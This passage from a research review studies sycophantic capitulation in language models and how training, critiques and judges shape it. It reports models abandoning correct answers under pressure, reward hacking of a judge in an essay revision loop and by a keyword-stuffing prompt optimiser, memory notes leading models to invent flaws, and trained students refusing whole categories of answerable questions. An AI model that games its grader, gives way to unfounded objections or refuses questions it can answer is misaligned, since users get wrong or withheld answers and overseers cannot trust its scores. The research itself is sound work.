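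Naming an alternative had a much larger effect. Post-trained models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12% to 52% of the questions they knew when it came with the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer. For most of them, firmness no longer did much to stop them from deferring. Critiques often point towards a different answer, so a reply that names one is probably closer to a critique than a bare "Are you sure?" is.

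Yang and colleagues' results seem to contradict the finding about base models. On their test of factual capitulation, base models scored between 59% and 78%, and the same lineages scored lower after supervised fine-tuning (51% to 61%). Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tülu 3, scored 59%, but in Yao and colleagues' test it gave up at most a fifth of its answers at any level of firmness.

The two tests put different pressure on the model. In Yang and colleagues' test, users went through four kinds of rebuttal, from simple contradiction to arguments and citations, and a judge read the model's free-form replies to mathematical and medical questions. In Yao and colleagues' test, the same Llama model changed about half of its answers once the user named an alternative, which is close to 59%, so the wording of the objection may explain much of the gap. Base models also tend to ramble and invent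 new questions. Yang and colleagues filtered out such replies, but a judge could still mistake a rambling reply for a changed answer.

A model may also change its answer for reasons unrelated to the objection. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, controlled for this across 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They showed each model a short moral story, filled in its verdict ("wrong" or "acceptable"), and then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark about looking at the question again. At the end of the first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B changed its verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark alone. A study without this control would have counted such changes as capitulation.

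After subtracting such changes, Huang and Cai still found capitulation in most lineages before post-training. Post-training then raised or lowered it, typically by about 11 percentage points. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps, when the developers began adding instruction data late in pretraining. In Apertus v1 8B, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. A model that researchers call a base model may therefore already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

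Huang and Cai's questions also had only two possible verdicts, so objecting to one implied the other. Yao and colleagues' base models kept their answers less often on the one dataset with two-option questions, which suggests that the number of options matters.

### What preference training adds

The studies agree more about preference training when comparing the same models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints on 1,000 MMLU questions that every model answered correctly, using eleven objections that did not suggest another answer. The table shows how capitulation changed between supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

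| Study | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Fell | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | 50.9% to 45.1% | 60.5% to 63.8% |
| Blank and colleagues | Fell slightly | 12% to 32% |

Whether capitulation rises or falls depends on the model, and the size of the change depends on the test. Blank and colleagues traced much of OLMo 3's increase to the models that wrote its preference data. In nearly half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model capitulated 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and OLMo 3 learned this tendency from it. Training on these pairs alone gave a capitulation rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed so that the smaller model's answers were preferred.

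The preference data looked harmless, so reading it would not have warned the developers. Preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time.

The more familiar explanation is that graders like agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimising a reward makes a model more sycophantic. For weak optimisation, their result comes down to

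change in agreement ≈ β · p(1 − p) · (r̄₁ − r̄₀).

Here p is the probability that the model agrees with a user's false claim before training, and β is how strongly training optimises for the reward. r̄₁ and r̄₀ are the average rewards for replies that agree with the user and replies that correct the user. Sycophancy rises when agreeing replies have the higher average reward. The averages matter less under stronger optimisation, where a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can be enough to increase sycophancy even if correcting replies have the higher average.

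The starting point matters because of the factor p(1 − p). For the same difference in reward, a model that agrees half the time changes about 13 times as fast as one that agrees 2% of the time. If a model never agrees, there is no agreement for the reward to reinforce.

To see how often rewards favour agreement, the researchers had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. The overall effect of preference training therefore depends on the mix of prompts and the reward model, which fits the opposite results for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. In the theory, the difference in reward comes from human labellers' choices, but Blank and colleagues' results suggest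 that a model can become more sycophantic even when the labels don't favour agreement.

Human preferences for agreement are also fairly weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices. People chose the more agreeable answer over the less agreeable one by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and in all three datasets the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference was often strongest when the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral claim, it was 23.4 points in one dataset and slightly negative in another.

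Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as a fault only when the user's claim doesn't deserve it, which is a stricter standard than whether a model shares a user's opinions. The largest effect came from placing a short description of the user before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models and by 21 points in the most affected model. Training had a smaller effect. Llama 3.2 3B showed 3 points more inappropriate agreement when trained with judges told to emphasise values such as supportiveness than when trained with judges told to favour the opposite. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions.

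### What an auditor can attribute to critiques

To tell whether critique training made a model more deferential, an auditor needs to run the same test on the trained model and on the checkpoint where critique training began. For example, a critique-trained OLMo 3 7B might give up 32% of its right answers under Blank and colleagues' objections. That rate would be unchanged if critique training began after preference training, but 20 points higher than before if it began after supervised fine-tuning.

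A similar model is a poor substitute for the exact checkpoint, because two models with the same average deference can defer on different questions. Hermes 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model. In one of Huang and Cai's stories, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. An opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's probability of dropping its verdict on this story from 0.12 to 0.94, but raised Llama's only from 0.49 to 0.60. For Tülu 3 70B, Huang and Cai used earlier checkpoints to predict which fifth of the questions would be most sensitive to pressure. The model's own checkpoint from preference training correctly identified 90% of those questions, compared with 50% for a model trained from the same base by another route.

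Comparing the trained model with its starting checkpoint still doesn't separate the effect of critiques from that of RL. In Yang and colleagues' tests, OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in a final stage of RL with automatically checked rewards, a bigger rise than supervised fine-tuning or preference training had produced. Blank and colleagues found that capitulation on factual questions stayed about the same through that stage. RL can evidently change one form of deference without changing another, so the auditor also needs a copy of the model trained with the same RL but no critiques. Because RL may also change firmness, the auditor should compare push among equally firm answers as well as flips.

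There is still a theoretical reason to expect critique training to increase deference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's result holds for any behaviour and any fixed reward, so it applies to changing an answer after an objection. In the DeepMind training, repeating an answer after an objection earns no reward, while changing it sometimes earns the full reward, so RL should make the model more likely to change its answers.

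## Telling justified revision from capitulation

A model that changes its answers more often after critique training may be correcting more errors, abandoning more right answers, or both. To tell which, an auditor has to know whether each answer was right before and after the critique, and what kind of critique the model received.

### The four-transition test

The auditor records whether the model answers a question correctly before and after it receives a critique. Each case is one of four transitions: wrong to right, right to wrong, right to right, or wrong to wrong. The auditor then repeats the test from the same first answers with other critiques. A valid critique points to a real error or supplies sound evidence. An empty one, such as "Are you sure?", gives no reason, and a misleading one argues for something false.

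| Transition | Valid critique | Empty critique | Misleading critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | Justified revision, probably with the critique's help | Justified revision; the model found the error itself | Justified revision in spite of the critique |
| Right to wrong | The model misread sound evidence | Capitulation | Capitulation, though a clever argument might mislead anyone |
| Right to right | Nothing needed changing | The model kept its answer | The model rejected the argument or ignored it |
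| Wrong to wrong | The model failed to use the critique | The model did not find its error | The critique may have got in the way |

A model that gives in to every objection and a model that reads critiques carefully can both do well in the top left cell, but their performance differs in the second row.

Final accuracy can't, because it mixes the two kinds of change with how often the model was right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open models to reconsider their answers without any outside critique. Two of the results, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and yes/no reading questions (BoolQ), look like this:

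| Model and task | Right to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 186 | 44 | 381 | 708 | +25.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 2,762 | 159 | 122 | 227 | −1.1 points |

Revision greatly improved the smaller model's accuracy and slightly reduced the larger model's. Both models corrected 35% of their wrong answers, but the smaller one changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5.4% for the larger. The larger model lost accuracy because 89% of its first answers were right, so it had many more to get wrong. A developer who looked only at the change in accuracy would have favored the smaller model's revisions, even though it abandoned right answers at a higher rate.

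The test, like Huang and Cai's study, needs a control for answers that change without an objection. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), eleven closed frontier models each answered again in two copies of a conversation, one with the user's objection and one with only the request for a final answer. Without the objection, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers in some arithmetic tests.

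The wording of a critique also affects whether models give in. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, audited SycEval, a widely used sycophancy benchmark, and found that adding a specific answer to an objection made models 14.1 to 49.5 points more likely to adopt what the user asserted. Moving the instruction about answer format from the objection into the question raised capitulation by 19.0 points in one small model and lowered it by 7.8 in another. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) had reported that helpful changes were most common after simple rebuttals and harmful ones after rebuttals with citations. But when the objection follows the model's answer, only the rebuttal with a citation names an alternative, so part of that difference may come from the named answer rather than the citation. Valid, empty and misleading critiques should therefore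 either all name an answer or all omit one, or the auditor should test each kind both ways.

Two smaller precautions help auditors avoid undercounting capitulation. A model that capitulates in 20% of its replies will seem never to do so if the auditor looks only at its most likely reply, so Gupta, Jindal and colleagues drew 20 replies per question. Automatic grading can also miss capitulation. Aamir (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found that searching replies for the right answer's text underestimated capitulation by 18 to 24 points.

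A low capitulation rate doesn't show that a model can tell when revision is justified, because the model may also resist valid corrections. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, Gemini 3.8 Flash capitulated the least but also accepted the fewest corrections, while Grok 4.6 capitulated about as rarely and accepted many more. Willingness to update isn't enough either. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested seven assistants and found that it did not make a model selective about which suggestions it accepted.

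### Rewarding the change of answer

The same four transitions can serve as a training signal. In *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a science question, receives a comment and answers again, and a judge marks both answers. The reward is

- +1.0 for wrong to right,
- +0.6 for right to right,
- −0.1 for wrong to wrong,
- −1.0 for right to wrong.

An ordinary final-answer reward gives 1 for a right second answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it doesn't distinguish a model that corrected itself from one that was right all along, or a model that abandoned a right answer from one that was wrong from the start. Under ReCrit's weights, the reward for keeping a right answer is 1.6 higher than for dropping it, and the reward for correcting a wrong answer is 1.1 higher than for leaving it. This makes the model somewhat more cautious about revising. For example, if revising corrects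 half of wrong answers and spoils every right one, it gives a higher expected reward than keeping the first answer once the chance that the first answer is wrong exceeds 0.67 with a final-answer reward, or 0.74 with ReCrit's weights.

The weights also create an odd incentive, because a model earns more reward for answering wrongly and then correcting itself than for being right twice. Xu and colleagues give most of the credit to the second reply, which should limit the problem. First-answer accuracy fell slightly on all three benchmarks for the 4-billion-parameter model and held steady or rose for the 9-billion-parameter model, so there is no clear sign that the models learned to exploit this incentive.

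ReCrit's comments come from templates that oppose the answer, support it or neutrally ask the model to verify it. None contains information about the solution. Xu and colleagues mix the three types to discourage the model from giving way to every objection, a habit the DeepMind training could encourage. But because the comments give no reasons, ReCrit teaches a model when to reconsider but not how to use what a critic has written.

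The researchers added the parts of the method to Qwen3.5-9B one at a time to see which mattered. The changes below are percentages of all questions, averaged over benchmarks in chemistry, biomedicine and earth science.

| Version | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy after the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.78 | 2.68 | 45.40 |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.89 | 3.72 | 45.03 |
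| Reward for transitions | 7.54 | 3.33 | 50.12 |
| With tuned weights | 7.27 | 2.17 | 51.24 |
| With extra weight on the second reply | 8.11 | 1.68 | 53.00 |
| With a module that settles the final answer | 13.54 | 4.58 | 55.59 |

Rewarding the final answer raised repairs and harmful flips by about a point each, so they cancelled out. Each rise amounts to only about six questions out of roughly 620, and a separate final-answer baseline in the same paper had fewer of both (1.70 and 1.55), so it is uncertain whether such a reward increases capitulation. The model did not learn to revise selectively in either run, whereas rewarding transitions more than doubled the repairs and raised harmful flips only from 2.68 to 3.33.

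The full system nevertheless makes more harmful flips than the base model in all six combinations of model and benchmark. In the ablation, harmful flips were at their lowest, 1.68, just before the last component was added, and rose when it was. That component is a second model of the same size that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks an answer, so it can overturn a right answer that the trained model had kept. An auditor should therefore test the trained model without it. However, the ablation covers only the 9-billion-parameter model. The largest increase, from 1.16% to 6.98%, was in the 4-billion-parameter model on the biomedical questions, and it is unknown how much the component contributed to it.

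Xu and colleagues' baselines also include a comparison close to the one this subject most needs. They trained the same models both with ordinary RL on final answers and with Critique-GRPO, which adds revisions guided by critiques of failed attempts. Converting the published percentages into questions and adding up both model sizes gives these totals out of 1,244:

| Training | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
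|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 26 |
| RL on final answers | 17 | 20 |
| Critique-GRPO | 62 | 31 |
| ReCrit, full system | 205 | 61 |

Compared with ordinary RL, critique training brought 45 more repairs and 11 more harmful flips. Nine of the 11 come from one model on one benchmark, so that increase may be due to chance. The increase in repairs is much less likely to be. The comparison suggests that critique training needn't make a model much more prone to capitulate, even when the training includes no mistaken objections. It doesn't show what the model learned about any judge.

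### Training a model to accept good evidence

A more direct test of the side effect is to train a model only to accept sound evidence, then check whether it gives in to unsound pressure. The closest published study is *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026). It used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets, covering common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), little-known facts (PopQA), fact-checking (EX-FEVER) and algebra problems (AQuA). Each question came with a passage supporting the right answer.

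For each model, the researchers built pairs of responses in which the preferred one switched to the right answer when given evidence, and they trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization. The training set contained no unsupported objections. They then measured, on new questions, how often evidence led the model to correct a wrong answer and how often the model dropped a right answer when the user suggested a wrong one with "I think the answer is …" and asked "Are you sure?"

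After the training, Llama 3.1 8B capitulated more on three of the four datasets, by 20.7 points on misconceptions, 11.7 on algebra and 4.2 on fact-checking, but 26.4 points less on little-known facts. Across all four models, the training improved the use of evidence in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but capitulation also rose in 7 of those 13: three of four for Llama 3.1 8B, two of three for Qwen3 8B, and one of three each for Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B.

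Learning to accept evidence can make a model easier to push around, as it did in 7 of 13 combinations, but it did the reverse almost as often. Some of the changes are also small in absolute terms. The misconceptions test had 120 questions, of which Llama 3.1 answered perhaps 50 correctly, so its 20.7-point change amounts to about 11 questions. With supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses instead, capitulation rose in 9 of the 14 combinations where the use of evidence improved, so the effect doesn't depend on training with pairs.

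Training in the opposite direction, with examples of keeping right answers under pressure, did harm more reliably. It reduced capitulation in 12 combinations, but in 9 of those it also worsened the use of evidence on at least one measure. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 capitulated 32.9 points less on fact-checking but accepted evidence about 50 points less. Training on both kinds of example improved both behaviours, by a lenient standard, in 10 of 16 combinations.

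How far this applies to critique training is uncertain. Ma and colleagues used reference passages, which supply facts but don't comment on the model's work, and they used preference training, whereas most critique methods use RL. They compared each trained model with the same model before training, so preference training itself may account for some of the change. The test objection also named a wrong answer, so the measured capitulation includes a readiness to adopt any suggested answer. But in both this study and the DeepMind training, the feedback was always worth following.

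An older experiment found that such training can make a model more resistant to one kind of objection and less resistant to another. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B on debates between models about trivia. When given false arguments, a version trained only to accept good persuasion adopted misinformation 85.8% of the time, up from 60.8% before training. But when a user wrote "I don't think so. Are you sure?", its accuracy fell by 9.5 points, compared with 33 for the original model. An auditor who tried only objections without arguments would have concluded that the training made the model more robust.

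The version trained on equal numbers of good and bad attempts at persuasion did best. It kept 80.4% of right answers, up from 54.5% before training, and accepted 68.7% of corrections, up from 61.5%. A model of this size can learn to tell justified revision from capitulation if its training examples require it to.

### Do both behaviours use the same machinery?

Ma and colleagues also examined the models' internals to find out why the two behaviours move together. For every neuron and attention head (a component that carries information from one part of the text to another), they estimated how much its response to the feedback shifted the balance between the right answer and a wrong one. They did this once for cases where the model was pressured over a right answer and once for cases where it was given evidence about a wrong one, then compared the 50 most influential components in each case.

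On the misconceptions questions, the two lists shared 32 to 45 of their 50 neurons and 26 to 35 of their 50 attention heads, depending on the model. Two random selections of 50 from more than 200,000 neurons would almost never share even one. The components also affected the models' answers. On PopQA, copying the activity of the top 5,000 components from a run with feedback into a run without it reproduced 63% to 85% of the shift in the answer.

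They then calculated the average change in each model's internal state under pressure and under evidence. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means unrelated, the similarity between these two directions of change averaged between 0.40 and 0.84 for every model and dataset. A developer who suppresses one direction will therefore tend to suppress the other, which helps explain the trade-offs in training.

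It doesn't follow that the models treat pressure and evidence as the same thing. Any change of answer has to pass through the neurons that produce the answer, and in three of the four models the influential neurons were most concentrated in the final layer, so randomly chosen neurons are a weak comparison. A better comparison would be the neurons that change an answer when no critic is involved. Both directions also capture whether the model received a second message, so they would overlap somewhat whatever the message said.

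The similarity scores can be misleading. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found a similarity of 0.785 between directions for capitulation and self-correction, but still got 0.6 to 0.9 after shuffling the labels. Lee withdrew the measurement and instead tested whether a classifier trained on the model's internal state to predict which wrong answers the model would correct could also predict which right answers the model would drop. It should be able to if a single tendency to change answers lay behind both behaviours.

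The result depended on how much the model could write before settling on an answer. When replies were cut off at 96 or 256 tokens (word fragments), the classifier predicted capitulation in all three models tested, and it added some information beyond the model's own confidence. With up to 1,024 tokens, it added none. A common tendency therefore seems to influence capitulation when models can't finish reasoning, but not when they can. Ma and colleagues found their shared neurons by reading the model's answer immediately after the feedback, with no reasoning in between, which is closer to the short-reply condition.

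Lee's objections were all empty, and whether they lowered accuracy also depended on reply length. With 96 tokens, Qwen3 4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers on MMLU and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, losing 1.3 points of accuracy. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% but corrected 43.2%, gaining 5.7 points. On easier science questions, it abandoned 3.6% at both lengths, while corrections rose from 21.3% to 49.6%. A test that demands a one-letter reply will therefore fail to measure much of a model's ability to correct itself. Since critique-trained models usually reason before they revise, auditors should let them reason during the test. Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

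Qwen3 4B still capitulated when it had more room to reason. With full replies, it abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%. In a test without reasoning, Lee eliminated capitulation by pushing the model's internal state towards keeping its answers, but corrections also fell from 13.8% to 1.5%.

### A habit or a model of the critic?

A model may capitulate because it has learned to change its answer after criticism from anyone, or because it predicts that only a change will satisfy this particular critic. The four-transition test can't distinguish these causes as long as the critic stays the same, because both produce the same right-to-wrong flips, but other results narrow the possibilities.

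A single general habit is too simple an explanation for how models respond to pressure. Huang and Zhang gave frontier models 240 short moral stories and compared users who stated the opposite verdict with users who only disputed the model's. How much a model moved under one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to how much it moved under the other (the average rank correlation was −0.01). GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often after a contrary opinion but only 4.7 points more often after a mild dispute. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with increases of 13.1 points after a contrary opinion and 21.7 points after a mild dispute. If these responses are habits, models have at least two, and training could strengthen one without changing the other.

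Much of what looks like deference to a person may just be a model using the text it is given. *Not One Belief* separated what a user does, such as objecting or agreeing, from any answer the user supplies. Supplying the right answer repaired at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did, and it worked with or without a statement that the model was wrong. Retrieved sentences also had strong effects, and in the worst case, one that lacked the answer made a model abandon 70% of its right answers. A search result has no feelings and gives no rewards, so we can explain this effect without assuming that the model is modeling a critic.

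Training can also teach a model to judge an answer without relying on how confident the speaker sounds. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict when their balanced version of Llama 3.1 8B would switch to the other side's answer. The probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative were enough to predict 95.9% of cases. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. This model had evidently learned to compare answers, at least in trivia.

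Polite agreement is a poor guide to what a model has learned about its critics. When Lee tested OLMo 2 7B on MMLU questions with full replies, it opened about 80% of them by conceding to the user but dropped only 19.7% of its right answers. When it had to answer without writing anything first, it never changed an answer. Counting concessions would therefore have greatly overestimated how often it capitulated.

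Yao and colleagues' professor and stranger had already shown that the source of a claim matters, and the same seems to hold for corrections. Before any extra training, Ma and colleagues gave the models the same supporting passage either as a reference note or as the user's own claim, introduced with "I think". The user's version corrected fewer errors in every model on average:

| Model | Errors corrected by a reference note | Errors corrected by the same text as the user's claim |
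|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.7% | 40.0% |

If the models' revisions had been mainly sycophantic, the user's own claim should have influenced their answers at least as much as the note did. The models seem instead to rank sources roughly by reliability, with reference works above people who say "I think". But "I think" also expresses doubt, so the models may have responded to the doubt rather than the source. On the misconceptions questions, the user's version did slightly better than the note, which neither explanation predicts.

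Researchers have also looked for signs of capitulation in a model's internal state before it replies. Aamir could not usefully predict it in two small models, although they abandoned over 40% of their correct answers. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) then tested eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found a usable internal direction for capitulation only above a certain size. Small models can evidently capitulate often without one. In larger models, the direction may show that the model is about to capitulate, but it would be present whether the cause was a habit or a prediction about the critic.

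Capitulation on its own is weak evidence of evaluator modelling, because the simplest explanation for a rise after critique training is that the model has picked up a habit of giving way. To detect more than a habit, an auditor has to keep the critique's wording fixed and vary the critic's stated record, as Shapira, Cheng and Orgad did. If training makes the model give way more to all critics equally, it has strengthened the habit. A model that distinguishes between critics more sharply than its starting checkpoint did has learned something about using information about the critic.

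## What a model picks up from the judge that scores it

A model can learn an evaluator's preferences without giving way under pressure. It might write longer answers because the judge gives them higher scores, or avoid a subject that the judge tends to score low. Researchers have studied this mostly with judges that give scores and no comments, so most of the evidence bears only indirectly on critique training. Of the main experiments below, only the oldest gave the model both critiques and scores.

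### Scores that rise in a revision loop

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a model edit college application essays and another copy judge them. The judge critiqued each draft and scored it from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality. The editing copy then used the critique and scores to revise the essay. Neither copy received any training during the experiment, so anything the editing copy learned about the judge had to come from the conversation. The loop ran for five rounds on 23 essays written by people, first with GPT-3.5 in both roles and then with GPT-4.

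Two other sets of scores served as checks. Three human graders scored each draft with the same rubric, without seeing the earlier drafts. An "offline" judge, the same language model with the same rubric, also scored each draft without seeing the earlier ones and had no influence on the revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the humans' and stayed high, while the humans' scores fell in the last round. This is *reward hacking*, a rise in a score without the improvement it is supposed to measure. Grammar was the only item on which the humans' scores kept rising with the judge's. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but less, and the humans liked its later drafts better.

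Much of the inflation probably came from the judge in the loop, which could see the author following its advice. The author may also have learned what GPT-3.5 scores highly in an essay and written to suit it. But the offline judge was also GPT-3.5, so that should have raised its scores too, and they stayed close to the humans'.

Pan and colleagues suggest instead that two copies of one model, acting as author and judge, share the same misreadings of the rubric and increasingly follow them. They varied whether each copy could see the last round of the conversation or the last three. When both copies saw the same amount, the judge's scores diverged from the humans' scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one copy saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant. If the judge simply became more generous as a conversation went on, it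 should have done so regardless of what the author could see, so this result favours their explanation. With only 23 essays in each setting, though, the test could have missed a real gap. Under either explanation, an auditor who lets the critic score the final draft will tend to overestimate how much the revisions helped.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a clearer case of a system exploiting what a judge rewards, without any change to a model's weights. An automatic optimiser was rewriting another model's prompt to raise a judge's score. It detected that the judge weighted certain keywords heavily, and rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of them. The score rose although the new text added nothing. The study also shows that a judge's verdicts can differ widely from people's. After tuning, a judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the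 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full test suite.

### Notes about what a user wants

Models with persistent memory can carry what they learn about a person into later conversations. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models a tool for writing notes. Some users described a painful event, such as losing a pet or a job, and asked for kindness. Others described a setback caused by careless feedback, such as a failed exam, and complained that they had been reassured instead of corrected. Each model then assessed mathematical solutions, arguments and poems in a new session where it could see its note. The models wrote these notes without any judge, critique or score.

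Notes about kindness made every model 26 to 35 percentage points more likely to prefer the weaker of two poems when the user had supposedly written it. Sonnet 4.6 chose the weaker poem 55% of the time, up from 21%. It also missed the error in 29.3% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22.0%. Notes about rigour had an even larger effect. The models claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of sound arguments without these notes, but Sonnet 5 did so in 64.5% with them, and Opus 4.7 in 60.5%.

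The models with rigour notes had turned a request made in one situation into a general rule. They were not simply giving users what they wanted, since people who want their errors caught don't want to be told about imaginary ones. About 92% of the notes on rigour and 48% of those on kindness contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work.

Another model decided whether the feedback alleged a flaw, so its errors could have affected these rates. But the notes also changed the grades the models gave olympiad proofs, which Liang and colleagues compared directly with reference grades. Notes on rigour led all five models to give strong proofs lower grades, by up to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 3. Notes on kindness led only two models to give flawed proofs higher grades. An auditor should clear a model's memory before testing it, since the effects of notes from earlier critique sessions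 could be mistaken for effects of training.

### What 814 training runs passed on

The most detailed evidence on training comes from Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They ran 814 RL runs to test what a student model learns from its grader and carries over to questions it never trained on. The students, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, answered short factual questions from memory or wrote "I don't know". The reward was 1 if the grader accepted the answer, 0 if it rejected it and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept. The students received only this number, with no critique.

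Each run trained on 750 questions and tested the student on about 750 others. The graders included an answer key, five open judges of roughly the students' size, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders with errors the researchers placed by hand. The open judges gave each answer a probability of being correct and accepted it if that probability was above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the main judge accepted so many wrong answers that its students learned to answer every question, so Yue and Vance also tried higher thresholds. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained student's answers. One judge with a threshold of about 0.98 rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, even though it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

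Students trained on **verdicts on single answers** learned little about their judge that transferred to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did, so the students had learned which wrong answers their judge would reward. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After its student was trained, it accepted 83% to 85% of the student's wrong answers on the training questions but 35% to 36% on new ones, which is what chance predicts.

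Correct verdicts hardly transferred either. As a baseline, Yue and Vance rewarded a student for giving the answer that most of its own samples had agreed on before training. Training with the answer key, with Sonnet or with a judge that could see the reference answer beat this baseline on new questions by only 0.4 to 1.2 points from changed answers, since a student can't learn facts from a grader that never states them.

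**Verdicts on a kind of question** did transfer to new questions of that kind. The 750 questions from one dataset included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama answered correctly before training. The main judge, at its strictest, rejected eleven of the twelve answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had previously named correctly, none of which had appeared in training. It still named the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

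To check that the twelve answers were the cause, Yue and Vance copied another strict judge's rejections into a fixed grader and changed only the grader's verdicts on those twelve.

| Former-state answers rejected in training | New former-state capitals Llama refused | New former-state capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

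With a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the same change raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%. Llama still answered more than 90% of all test questions, so an auditor watching the overall abstention rate would have missed the loss. Each figure in the table averages only two runs, which can differ widely (9% and 54% for Llama with no rejections). However, every run with all twelve answers rejected had more refusals than any run with no rejections.

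### A coarse rule in place of a copy

The students became more extreme than their judges. One strict judge rejected 84% of the correct former-state capitals that Llama gave, but also 46% of the correct present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused to give 89% of the former-state capitals and only 5% of the present-day ones. Llama also refused to give 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. The student had learned something closer to "don't answer questions about former states" than to a good internal model of the judge, which would have reproduced how much more often the judge rejected one kind of answer than the other.

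Much of this rule didn't depend on which judge did the training. Judges from four developers tended to reject the same right answers, and a majority vote of five judges removed 85% of the category for one student and 95% for the other. Yue and Vance could also use a student's internal state before training to predict fairly well which new questions it would refuse. A classifier given no information about the judge ranked a refused question above an answered one 90% of the time, compared with 93% for a classifier trained on the judge's verdicts.

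The students did, however, learn something specific to their own judge. On new questions, when one of two strict judges rejected a right answer that the other accepted, the first judge's student was more likely than the second's to reject it too. This held in 43 of 44 pairs of judges. The difference averaged 23 points at the strictest setting but only about 3 at the default threshold.

The **form of an answer** transferred more readily than most verdicts. A grader that accepted long wrong answers produced longer answers on new questions in all eight runs. Yue and Vance compared the effects of different grading errors by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions:

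| What the grader did | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepted an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges rejected | 0.09 |
| Accepted wrong answers that all the judges accepted | 0.26 |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejected right answers to certain visible kinds of question | 0.77 to 0.87 |

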